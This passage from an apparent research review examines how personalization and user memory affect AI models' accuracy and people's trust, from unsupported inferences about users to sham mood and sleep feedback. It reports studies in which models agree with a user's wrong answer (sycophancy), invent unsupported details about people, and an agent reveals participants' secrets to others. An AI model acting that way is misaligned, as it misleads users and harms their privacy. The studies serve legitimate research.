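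Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about these people into four groups: claims that restated the evidence, extended it by one common-sense step, relied on a stereotype, or had no basis. The last two groups counted as going beyond the evidence. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with the model 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

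Every model tested, including the strongest, went beyond the evidence in at least 35% of its claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate at 35.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 35.4%. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest at 48.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the fourth-lowest rate at 38.5%, compared with 45.1% for the company's older GPT-4o mini, so newer models may do somewhat better.

The share of unsupported claims varied more by task than by model. It was 27.0% for birthday gifts, where a model can use a stated hobby, and 57.8% for apartments. In letters of recommendation, 40.4% of claims had no basis at all, because such letters usually praise specific achievements and the models had none to cite.

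The judge checked whether the three facts supported a claim, so a correct guess about someone's apartment still counted against the model. The figures are therefore not error rates. Anyone who asks an assistant to describe a home it has never seen is also asking it to invent details. The figures would be more worrying if users believed such details came from their data.

The same models were much more careful when the researchers asked them directly what they could infer about a person and on what evidence. The judge then rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences. This suggests that the models can usually separate supported conclusions from guesses, but often do not when they are writing something else. Asking a model to check its own writing helped only partly. Most models were fairly good at picking out their own worst responses, but Qwen3-8B flagged only 13.0% of its claims, the lowest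 share of any model, although the judge found that it had the most unsupported claims.

Unsupported claims could do lasting damage if an assistant saves them to memory. In a pilot, Sun, Zhang and Sheng had the models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. In one profile, the model kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. But the pilot had only two invented users, and the researchers told the models to keep earlier attributes, so it does not show how fast a commercial assistant would accumulate mistakes.

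The memories ChatGPT saved about real users were more closely tied to what those users had said. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories donated by 80 people, who had obtained them under European data-protection law. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these without a detectable request. About half described a person's inner life, most often a wish or a goal.

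GPT-4o compared each memory with the user's earlier messages and saved memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers also rated 50 of the memories, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's about 94% of the time. The average user with saved memories had about 32, so by these ratings roughly three had weak support or none.

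The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 84% for memories directly grounded in what users said. It is based on how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's text, which can miss a change of meaning. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else.

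A memory with weak support can still be true. GPT-4o rated one user's name as unsupported, probably because the name came from an uploaded file that the researchers did not have. A well-supported memory can also go out of date. Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT stored, but did not test whether these memories made later answers better or worse.

### Personal details that do not apply

Even a correct memory can make an answer worse if it is irrelevant to the request. Suppose someone who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that searches for related memories may find the preference and recommend fast dance tracks. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a test from cases like this one. For each request, a model had to decide whether to ignore a stored preference, use it as one consideration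 among others or let it determine the answer.

People ignored the preference 86% of the time when that was the right choice. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models were instructed to judge whether each memory applied. The models did much better when the preference should have determined the answer. GPT-4.1 was right in 96% of those cases, close to the 98% for people. The models therefore erred mostly by using too much personal information.

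The task was harder with several irrelevant preferences. When shown three to eight, people correctly rejected all of them in 75% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0%. Feng and colleagues concluded that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant memories. Their results only partly fit that pattern, since the weakest model also scored lowest when shown a single preference. They tested nothing newer than GPT-5. The test also measured judgments of relevance, so a mistake such as a badly chosen playlist is a poor recommendation rather than a factual error.

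Personal history can also lead models to get facts about the world wrong. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) paired 500 questions about users' past chats with 500 factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. They tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B). When they added retrieved chat history to the prompt, the models answered 8.8% to 40.4% of the factual questions correctly.

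To find out how much of this was due to the history, the researchers trained a detector that reads a model's internal activity. When the detector predicted that the history was interfering with a factual answer, they subtracted the change the history had caused. Accuracy on factual questions rose to 80.8% for all three models, which suggests the models could have answered most of these questions without the history. But accuracy on questions about the user fell by 4 to 10 percentage points, because the correction sometimes removed the effect of history the model needed.

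Two features of the design probably make the harm look larger than it would be in everyday use. The researchers chose factual questions that resembled each user's past conversations but could not be answered from them. Their prompt also told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", which is unsuitable for a question about world history, whereas a commercial assistant can treat chat history as optional.

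The same team tried to measure the effect on learning, using small models rather than people as students and larger models as teachers. Students taught by a personalized model were on average 10.5% less accurate afterward. However, the team told the ordinary teachers to explain everything in detail, step by step, and the personalized teachers to be concise, so some or all of the difference could be due to the quality of the explanations.

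In a larger set of models, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found little sign that personal details make factual errors worse. Their paper, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, mainly for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user instead of answering correctly. They gave the models 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, along with a user's statement that she strongly believed a particular wrong answer. In some runs they also described her age, education, personality and circumstances.

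The user's mistaken opinion caused most of the drop in accuracy. Without the personal description, it lowered average accuracy by 14 percentage points on philosophy questions and 15 on law questions. With the description, the drops were 15 and 16 points. Most models agreed with the wrong answer about equally often in both conditions, and one, Mistral Small 3.2, agreed less often on law questions when it had the description. The experiment shows that personal details do not add much to this kind of sycophancy. It does not show whether they affect accuracy in other ways, because the researchers did not test a description without the mistaken opinion.

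These results and those of Sun, Zhan and colleagues may both be right. A model might mistake something in a past chat on a similar topic for the answer to a law question, but it could not do so with a user's age or temperament. The studies also used different prompts and models. If the content of the data explains the difference in results, an assistant that retrieves closely related emails is more at risk of this error than one that knows only a few general facts about its user.

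On questions without a correct answer, Kelley and Riedl found that personal details changed both tone and substance. An AI judge compared replies written with and without the user's description. For personal advice, it rated the personalized reply more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%, so the models were kinder but also questioned the user's assumptions more often. In 70% of debate comparisons, it rated the personalized reply more open to the user's opinion and less confident. Warmth is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is simply agreeing, although a user may not notice the difference.

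### Answers from real accounts

Most of these tests used invented users, and companies usually test models with no user information. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared such tests with answers from real accounts. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own chatbots and return the replies. They also put the questions directly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without personal history.

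Replies from real accounts varied much more. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla 93% of the time without personal history and 35% of the time in real accounts. People often want variety in recommendations, but it can be a problem when a question has one right answer. On one medical question, real accounts produced all four answer choices, including some that never appeared in the ordinary tests.

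Only four of the 13 questions had a correct answer, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models already answered inconsistently. The study therefore cannot show whether personal history raises or lowers accuracy in general. Some of the differences may also have come from instructions the chat product added to the model rather than from personalization.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues gave both models 514 general-knowledge questions along with the chat history or profile of a simulated user, using ten users of each kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with these users than in any of its ordinary runs. The variation between users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Both models have since been replaced, but any published accuracy score for a model tested without user data still does not cover the system a person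 uses after connecting her email and saving a year of memories.

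## Experiments that vary personalization and measure trust

To test directly for excess trust, researchers would let an assistant read some participants' records but not others', ask participants how likely each answer was to be correct, and then check the answers. No known experiment does all of this. Researchers have varied some form of personalization and measured trust, persuasion or reliance, usually on tasks with no correct answer. Studies of shopping software and health advice mostly linked personalization to higher trust. In newer experiments with language models, personalization made little difference to trust, or lowered it when an agent revealed people's secrets.

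### Shopping software and health advice

The expectation that personalization raises trust comes in large part from research on recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, ran an experiment with two commercial agents. People who saw an agent as more personalized had more cognitive trust in it, a reasoned belief in qualities such as its honesty, and more emotional trust, a feeling of security and comfort in relying on it. Both kinds of trust made people more willing to use the agent. Cognitive trust made them more willing to let the agent decide for them only by increasing emotional trust, but it also directly increased their willingness to use the agent as an aid to their own decision.

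This result is about perceived personalization, or how personal an agent seemed to the shopper. Someone who liked an agent for another reason might have rated it as both more personal and more trustworthy, so the link does not show how much trust would rise if a company made the same agent more personal. Higher trust could also have been deserved, since an agent that knows a shopper wants a light laptop for travel can make better suggestions than one that doesn't. Komiak and Benbasat reported what people intended to do, not whether the suggestions suited them.

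The evidence from health care has similar weaknesses. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues (2024) as showing that personalized AI health advice raises both kinds of trust. The study tried to vary personalization, but they also cite it as an example of how hard that is, because participants may not notice the difference. If they don't, a rise in trust may reflect how personal the advice seemed rather than which version they received. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* cites another study, on public acceptance of smart healthcare services, in which personalization predicted trust. That result is a correlation between opinions, not the effect of changing a service.

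People may also be reluctant to use AI because they think it cannot treat them as individuals. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI to a human only when they thought the AI was more capable and the decision did not call for personalization. Patients often preferred a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for diagnosing skin cancer because they felt the diagnosis required understanding their own circumstances. Giving the system their medical records might address that concern, but the meta-analysis compared AI with humans, not personalized AI with ordinary AI.

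### The same arguments with personal framing

Researchers can use a language model to change the framing of an answer while keeping its arguments the same. Yazan and colleagues did this with 407 people in the United Kingdom, who judged an invented plan to protect a city from floods. In the scenario, experts had assessed a system of automatic barriers and recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and made both judgments again.

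Every version of the assistant used the same pre-written arguments to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks. About half of the participants got contextualized answers, which mentioned their job, field of study or hobby and explained the arguments with analogies from it. About half got warm answers, with emojis and praise for the question. Combining the two features gave four groups of 100 to 103 people. Participants generally noticed the contextualization. Those who received it gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 for whether the assistant had used their background, compared with 3.9 for the others.

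| Version of the assistant | Emotional trust (1–7) | Competent trust (1–7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Switched from approving to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualized | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, general | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, contextualized | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 | 56% |

The last column covers only people who had approved the budget at first.

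Neither feature detectably changed trust. The researchers estimated that contextualization lowered competent trust, their counterpart to cognitive trust, by 0.20 points on the seven-point scale. The standard error gives a 95% range from a fall of 0.46 points to a rise of 0.06, so a large increase is unlikely. The researchers adapted their questions from Komiak and Benbasat's. The competent trust questions covered whether the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity, but not whether its answers were correct.

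The general, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers found that contextualization alone made the assistant about 7.6 points less persuasive, and warmth alone about 7.7 points less. With both features, the assistant was 3.6 points less persuasive than the general, neutral version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of contextualization therefore depended on tone. Averaged over both tones, contextualization reduced persuasiveness by only 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The effects of each feature alone were also smaller than those the study had an 80% chance of detecting, so another experiment of the same size might not find them.

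Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references diluted the arguments by making answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the flood budget. Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations increased belief, so the effect of length may depend on what the extra words contain. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the references added as many words to the warm answers without making them less persuasive. References to a person's background may have seemed natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a neutral one. Yazan and colleagues could not test these ideas because they did not ask participants whether the answers felt relevant, unnatural or manipulative.

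Reliance was high with every version. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of the 116 who had rejected it then approved it. The differences between groups were not significant. People put an assistant's view above that of experts even without personal framing.

Trust scores also did not reliably predict who would follow the assistant. People with higher competent trust were more likely to reject the budget. People who said they knew more about AI had lower competent trust in the assistant but were more likely to follow it. The researchers measured trust after the final decision, so people may have partly adjusted their ratings to fit that decision.

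This experiment tested framing, so it bears only indirectly on answers grounded in a user's own data. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment could measure reliance on the assistant but not overreliance. Because everyone received the same arguments, it also could not show whether personal framing makes people more critical of weak arguments, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

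### Conflicting results on persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion have also disagreed about personalization. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that a personalized GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did on many political topics, according to Yazan and colleagues' review of this work. Personalization worked for opinions of low to moderate strength, but not for strongly held ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with about 77,000 participants, found that it added little. They tailored arguments to people's demographics or existing views, through instructions to the model or extra training. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was small compared with that of changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy.

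The choice of comparison group explains some of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with people about politics and tailor their answers to the preferences each person had given. After three experiments, an unplanned analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a control group that received no personalized answers and found no significant difference. Without such a group, researchers can easily mistake the effect of something else, such as a model's skill at answering objections, for an effect of personalization. Comparisons with human opponents have a similar problem, since a language model differs from a person in many other ways.

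The studies also used different information about people. Some tailored arguments to age, occupation or political views. Matz and colleagues (2024) matched messages to psychological traits such as personality, and found the matched messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz (2024) argued that matching a trait should matter only if people care about that trait. A person who thinks of her job mainly as a way to pay the rent may be unmoved by an argument tailored to her occupation.

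Personalization may also have more effect when it changes what an assistant recommends or argues than when it changes only the framing. Yang and colleagues (2026) matched an AI system's explanations to the criteria people used to make decisions, which raised agreement with its advice in two of three tasks. Yazan and colleagues discuss other experiments that found higher trust when an assistant shared the user's opinions or when product recommendations matched what the user wanted, though their own assistant did neither.

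These two ways of fitting content to a person affect excess trust differently. A laptop recommendation that matches a buyer's needs is a better recommendation, so some extra trust is justified. An assistant that repeats a user's opinion about a factual question may gain trust without becoming more accurate. None of the persuasion studies can separate justified trust from excess trust, because a change of political opinion is not right or wrong in the way that a contract date is.

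### An agent with people's private information

Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that used real personal information, which brings their experiment closer to own-data grounding. The agent represented 450 people in the United States, each in a text conversation about either a week's work or a family trip. AI characters with mostly scripted lines played the colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, participants supplied facts the agent would need, such as the tasks they had finished or the hotel price they could afford. They also supplied three things they would not want the group to know. The researchers' examples included a therapy appointment and credit card debt. The researchers arranged all of this information as notes and calendar entries, much as an agent would find it in a connected account.

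The agent could read everything for a third of the participants, everything except the secrets for another third, and nothing for the rest. The researchers also varied how much the agent did alone. In one version, people approved every message before the agent sent it, and in another they approved none. In the third, the agent paused for approval only when a second AI model detected sensitive information in a message.

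All 150 participants whose agent had full access saw it include at least one of their secrets in a message, with an average of 2.4 disclosures per participant. The agent was told to use relevant information, with no warning to protect secrets, and the script gave it opportunities to disclose them. For example, one colleague asked whether anything stressful was happening outside work.

The table shows differences in trust among the nine groups, calculated from the researchers' statistical model. Each figure is the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, from the group whose agent had full access and needed approval for every message.

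| What the agent could read | Approval for every message | Approval when risk is detected | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Everything except the secrets | +0.88 | +0.65 | +0.86 |
| Nothing | +0.97 | +0.87 | +0.65 |

When people approved every message, they trusted the agent with full access almost a full point less than the agent with no access. Access to ordinary personal details without the secrets lowered trust only slightly, so most of the loss came with access to the secrets. The experiment cannot show whether people minded the agent knowing the secrets or only minded it repeating them. Testing this would have required a group whose agent knew the secrets but didn't repeat them, which is what people would want from a real assistant.

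Of the 150 people whose agent had full access, 94 said its messages contained sensitive information. The other 56 missed details they had marked as private a few minutes earlier. Statistical analysis linked the drop in trust partly to noticing the disclosures and partly to feeling less in control. If more people had noticed, the average loss of trust might have been larger.

Asking people to confirm only the messages that the detector flagged as risky reduced the loss of trust. The trust gap between full access and access without the secrets was 0.88 points when people approved every message and 0.16 when they approved only risky ones. Most of this change came from higher trust in the agent with full access. The gap between full access and no access also narrowed, from 0.97 points to 0.38, but that change was not statistically significant.

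People felt more in control when the agent asked for their approval less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and make them feel responsible for the agent's work, while an occasional request draws attention to a real problem. They also reported that people noticed disclosures more often when the agent paused only for risky messages. With full access, 68% did so under this design, compared with 62% when the agent always paused and 58% when it never did. Each group had 50 people, so the gaps are only three and five people, too few to show that the design made people more vigilant.

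The design also depends on the detector, which raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 that contained sensitive information. Participants who experienced a missed warning reported trust about 0.6 points lower than those who did not.

The result does not show that people believed the agent's statements less. Some of the trust questions were about reliability, but several asked whether the agent was deceptive, underhanded or likely to cause harm, and a person whose agent has just mentioned her debts to her aunt has good reason to answer yes. The researchers did not score whether the agent's statements were correct. An agent without any notes could hardly know which tasks someone had finished that week, so full access probably made its statements more accurate but lowered people's trust in it. Scores on a trust questionnaire could therefore fall as accuracy rises in this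 kind of task.

### Five days with a personalized adviser

These experiments each involved a single session, and people might need longer to form a view of an assistant that knows them. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the assistant kept nothing between sessions. A second received summaries of the earlier conversations, as an assistant with memory would. A third received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long survey about the person's life, personality and hobbies. Participants rated the second and third versions well above the first for how much the assistant seemed to know about them.

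Personalization did not detectably raise competence ratings. On the first day, average ratings in the personalized groups were within 0.03 points of those in the control group, and the margins of error make a starting difference of more than about 0.3 points unlikely. Ratings then rose by 0.14 points a session in every group, or about half a point from the first day to the fifth, with no detectable difference in the rate. Ratings of usefulness followed the same pattern. A company that turned on memory and saw its users' confidence grow over a week could easily credit memory for growth that would have happened without it.

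Participants in the personalized groups were less willing to follow the advice on the first day, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That cannot explain the result for memory, because the assistant had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions about how to personalize, which were the same in the memory and survey versions, may have caused the difference. Willingness to follow advice rose in all three groups after the first day, fastest in the survey group.

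After the last session, the researchers tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants had to list new uses for a household object with help from the AI, which included some impossible uses among its suggestions. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. On average, people in the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and people in the survey group accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant. The memory group also accepted about 0.48 more plausible suggestions, which was significant before any correction for multiple comparisons.

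The estimates are too rough to establish that memory made people readier to accept plausible suggestions but not impossible ones, though they suggest that pattern. The 95% range for impossible suggestions accepted in the memory group runs from about 0.3 fewer to 0.5 more, so the increase could have been as large as it was for plausible ones. The suggestions also had nothing to do with the participants' lives, so the task tests whether personal conversations lead people to trust an assistant on an unrelated matter. People may be more or less careful with answers about themselves.

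The study has no accuracy score to compare with the competence ratings, since relationship advice is hard to mark as right or wrong. But its results make it less likely that memory alone causes a large rise in general confidence, at least within a week. They also help explain the result with the indiscreet agent. In this study, personal details stayed between the participant and the assistant, and people did not find the personalized versions significantly creepier than the ordinary one.

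Personalization may change how people see an assistant without changing how good they think it is. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025), also lasting several sessions, in which the assistant's access to past chats did not affect how much people liked it but made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. People might forgive an assistant's mistakes more readily, or check its answers less, if they see it as a friend, but neither experiment measured that.

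### Ratings and test scores together

Only one small pilot measured both people's opinion of a personalized assistant and their success with it. Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, had users of a customer-data platform answer two sets of eight questions from its certification exams, with ten minutes per set. They could consult an ordinary AI assistant for one set and a version that adjusted its explanations to their expertise for the other. A coin toss decided which assistant came first. The personalized version gave novices more examples and step-by-step directions, and gave experts shorter answers with more technical terms. The researchers estimated each person's expertise from their role and experience, so the pilot tested contextualization rather than an assistant that reads a user's records.

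Of the 16 participants, three never consulted the assistant. The other 13 rated the personalized version slightly more helpful than the ordinary one, at 3.08 out of 5 compared with 2.84. On questions where they used the assistant, they answered 62.0% correctly with the personalized version and 58.1% with the ordinary one. Novices and experts did better with personalization and intermediate users did worse, though each group had only four or five people. With so few participants, chance could account for all of these differences.

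Even in a larger study, these figures would not measure excess trust. Helpfulness ratings do not show how accurate people thought the answers were. Participants rated the personalized answers slightly harder to understand and slightly less suited to their expertise, so someone could find an answer helpful overall and still doubt parts of it. Exam scores do not measure the assistant's accuracy either, because they also depended on participants' own reasoning and luck. On questions they had not already known, participants said that the ordinary version gave them the answer directly 47% of the time and that they worked it out from the replies 18% of the time. With the personalized version, those shares were 23% and 35%. They guessed on the rest.

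Siyan and colleagues also observed that experts were more likely to recognize and ignore the assistant's false statements, which other users often missed. Experts mostly used the assistant to check what they already believed, while less experienced users consulted it when they were unsure. People asking about their own lives can be doing either.

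## Experiments that give people false or random readings about themselves

Some experiments separate belief from accuracy by giving people random or invented readings about themselves. Participants think a system has analyzed their writing, sleep or genes, but the result is not based on their data. If they believe it anyway, something other than accuracy must explain their belief, such as how the researchers described the system or the participants' own search for ways the reading matches them.

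If a gauge shows a good or bad mood at random, about half the people who look at it will see their actual mood by chance. They can correctly call that reading accurate, though they would be wrong to expect the same of the next one. Some of these experiments collected only a single accuracy rating, which doesn't show whether people believed just that reading or believed the system was accurate in general.

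### A random mood gauge

For *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker built a web page with a text box and a gauge, which they called the E-meter. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. The participants read on the page that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. In fact the gauge moved slightly up or down at random after each word of more than four letters, so it seemed to skip uninformative words such as "the". Over time it drifted in one direction.

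Participants rated the gauge's accuracy from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). The median rating was 5, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. Many participants therefore judged a random gauge to be accurate even though they were in the best position to know how they felt.

Several participants had tested the gauge. One noticed that it rose after the words "father" and "trust", and concluded that it treated family and trust as good things. Another added positive words to the end of a gloomy text, saw little reaction and found this "somewhat impressive". Others made excuses for a bad match. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another first called the gauge somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been unpleasant, then called it rather accurate because the other two had been happy.

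Three participants seemed to think that the gauge had detected feelings they had left out of their writing. One of them saw a strongly negative reading for a text that mostly listed minor problems and some good moments. This participant thought the text alone should have produced a nearly neutral reading, but the week had been emotionally hard. Someone who reasons this way will rarely notice the gauge's errors, because even a mismatch between the reading and the text suggests to them that the gauge has detected feelings the text left out.

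The pilot is weaker evidence than these remarks make it seem. Four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers. They tried early versions of the page, which the researchers changed after each of them. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Springer and Whittaker (2018) later reported in *What Are You Hiding?* that people in the pilot, too, rated the gauge as less accurate when its reading was further from their own view of their writing, so they did not ignore mismatches altogether. Some of the high ratings probably came from people whose gauge happened to move in line with their own view.

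Nor is it foolish to believe researchers who say that a gauge works. Suppose that a participant starts out 90% sure of it, and that a working gauge would show the right direction 85% of the time and a random one 50% of the time. These figures are invented. After one mismatch, the probability that the gauge works is:

P(works | mismatch) = (0.90 × 0.15) / (0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.135 / 0.185 ≈ 0.73

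She should still think it probably works. A second, independent mismatch would lower the probability to about 45%, but participants in the pilot saw only one final reading. Users of a commercial assistant also start from a company's description of what it can do, though they have many more chances to discover that it is wrong.

### A working gauge that shows its reasons

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, replaced the random gauge with one that worked, though not very well. They trained a simple statistical model on 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own mood. The model gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and combined the weights into a reading. On entries held back for testing, it explained a quarter of the variation in mood and was off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to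 100.

The researchers made one version that showed only the gauge and another that also colored each word according to its weight, so that users could see where the reading came from.

In a first study, 12 students used the E-meter while thinking aloud. One student who had seen only the gauge thought it was inaccurate and could not tell what it was responding to. After seeing the colored words, this student worked out that a story about a best friend's arrest had scored too well because the words "best friend" were positive. But for another student, the colored words undermined a theory about how the gauge worked that had seemed sound until then.

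A second study tested this on 41 people recruited online. They used seven-point scales to rate how positive their writing was, how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the E-meter was. The difference between the first two ratings measured the mismatch. The table shows the accuracy ratings that the researchers' statistical model predicts for mismatches of different sizes.

| Mismatch between the user's view and the gauge (points) | Accuracy rating, gauge only | Accuracy rating, gauge and colored words |
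|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

People who saw only the gauge judged it almost entirely by whether it agreed with them, with a correlation of −0.90 between mismatch and perceived accuracy. When colored words explained the reading, the correlation was −0.18, which could be due to chance. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation reduced the resolution of people's trust, because their ratings no longer closely followed the quality of the reading.

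The colors lowered ratings of good readings by exposing small mistakes. One user who had written "I was not thrilled" saw "thrilled" marked as very positive. Another, whose family life had been unhappy, saw "family" in green. When the overall reading was wrong, the colors instead reassured people that the gauge was responding to their words and getting many of them right.

Some of this may be good judgment, since users were rating the whole system, and a gauge that reaches the right answer by misreading words deserves less confidence than one that reads them correctly. The groups were also small, with 23 people seeing only the gauge and 18 seeing the colored words. Still, the result for the plain gauge suggests that people notice when a reading contradicts their feelings, so the random gauge's median of 5 seems less likely to reflect unquestioning trust.

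Both studies measured accuracy against participants' own ratings, which they gave after watching the gauge. If the gauge had changed how they saw their writing, the mismatch would have looked smaller than it was.

### Readings that change how people feel

A reading can change the feeling it is supposed to measure. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) first surveyed 188 people. Many were interested in devices that track stress and emotion automatically, and many expected such devices to measure their emotions objectively. The researchers then showed 64 people feedback from a skin sensor that recorded electrodermal activity, the small changes in the skin's electrical properties that come with sweating. They presented this to some participants as a sign of being "alert and engaged" and to others as a sign of being "stressed", and gave the rest no interpretation.

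The researchers' interpretation significantly affected what participants thought they were feeling, even though participants described ways they had tested the system. Some set their own judgment aside and in effect treated the interpretation as a measurement, because they believed the sensor had information about their emotions that they lacked.

Accuracy is hard to measure when a reading can change how the user feels. If a woman feels tense because her watch shows that she is stressed, she will report that the watch was right. A company that checked its stress readings against users' reports would overestimate the readings' accuracy.

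People seem to rely more on false readings about themselves when they doubt their own judgment. *The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD*, a review of research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes an experiment in which researchers gave people false readings of how relaxed they were. Half of the participants were told that people are often too confident about their ability to relax and should monitor themselves closely. The false readings had a larger effect on how relaxed these participants felt, although the two groups did not differ on physical measurements. A later experiment on muscle tension produced the same result.

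### False sleep scores

Sleep is a good subject for such experiments because people cannot observe their own sleep directly, and people with insomnia often misjudge how much they get. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia a wrist monitor and a bedside display. Each morning for three days, the display showed a score, supposedly from the monitor, that the researchers had fixed in advance at either 1 (poor) or 4 (good).

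On days that began with a poor score of 1, participants reported more negative thoughts and more sleepiness. They also watched more closely for signs of tiredness and did more to protect themselves from its effects, such as napping or canceling plans. The monitor recorded no difference in their sleep between nights given good scores and nights given poor ones.

Unusually, Semler and Harvey asked participants whether they had believed the false scores. They excluded six people, about a fifth of those otherwise eligible, who had doubted at least one score. These people had doubts even though the researchers had avoided the top score of 5, which people in an earlier trial had not believed, and had not asked participants to write down how they thought they had slept. The reported effects apply to people who accepted the scores, and would probably have been smaller across everyone who saw them.

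A larger experiment also found effects on how people felt, but no significant effect on how they performed. Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia false feedback about their sleep through a watch when they got up. By the evening, those given bad scores felt less alert than those given good scores, by 0.79 standard deviations, and sleepier or more fatigued, by 0.55. The differences on a computer test of vigilance (0.12 standard deviations) and a test of attention to sleep-related material (0.20) were not significant, though with about 30 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone received feedback, so the study also cannot show whether bad scores made people feel worse or good scores made them feel better.

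*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022), a pilot study of people who described themselves as healthy sleepers, found no such effects. Participants kept a sleep diary for a week, having been told that an algorithm would use it to calculate a personal sleep score. On the seventh night, each received an email with a score of either 92 out of 100, in green with a smiling face, or 22 out of 100, in red with an unhappy face. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score made no significant difference to how active their minds were at bedtime or to the sleep they recorded over the following week.

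These participants were not clearly healthy sleepers. Their average score on a standard sleep questionnaire was 9.28, where anything above 5 suggests a significant problem. Semler and Harvey's participants with insomnia averaged 9.6 on the same questionnaire. This makes it harder to attribute the result to healthy sleepers being sure enough of their sleep to disregard a bad score, although that explanation would fit the finding that false readings have more effect on people who are in doubt.

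Other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Robson and colleagues measured bedtime thoughts and later sleep, whereas the insomnia studies measured how people felt during the same day. People may feel worse the morning they see a bad score but forget it by the next night. The participants also had good reason to doubt the score. It supposedly came from their own diaries, but people who were given the bad score, 22 out of 100, had recorded about 7.6 hours of sleep a night. The researchers did not ask whether anyone believed the score and could not tell how long anyone looked at it. They suggest that people might find a score from a wearable device easier to believe.

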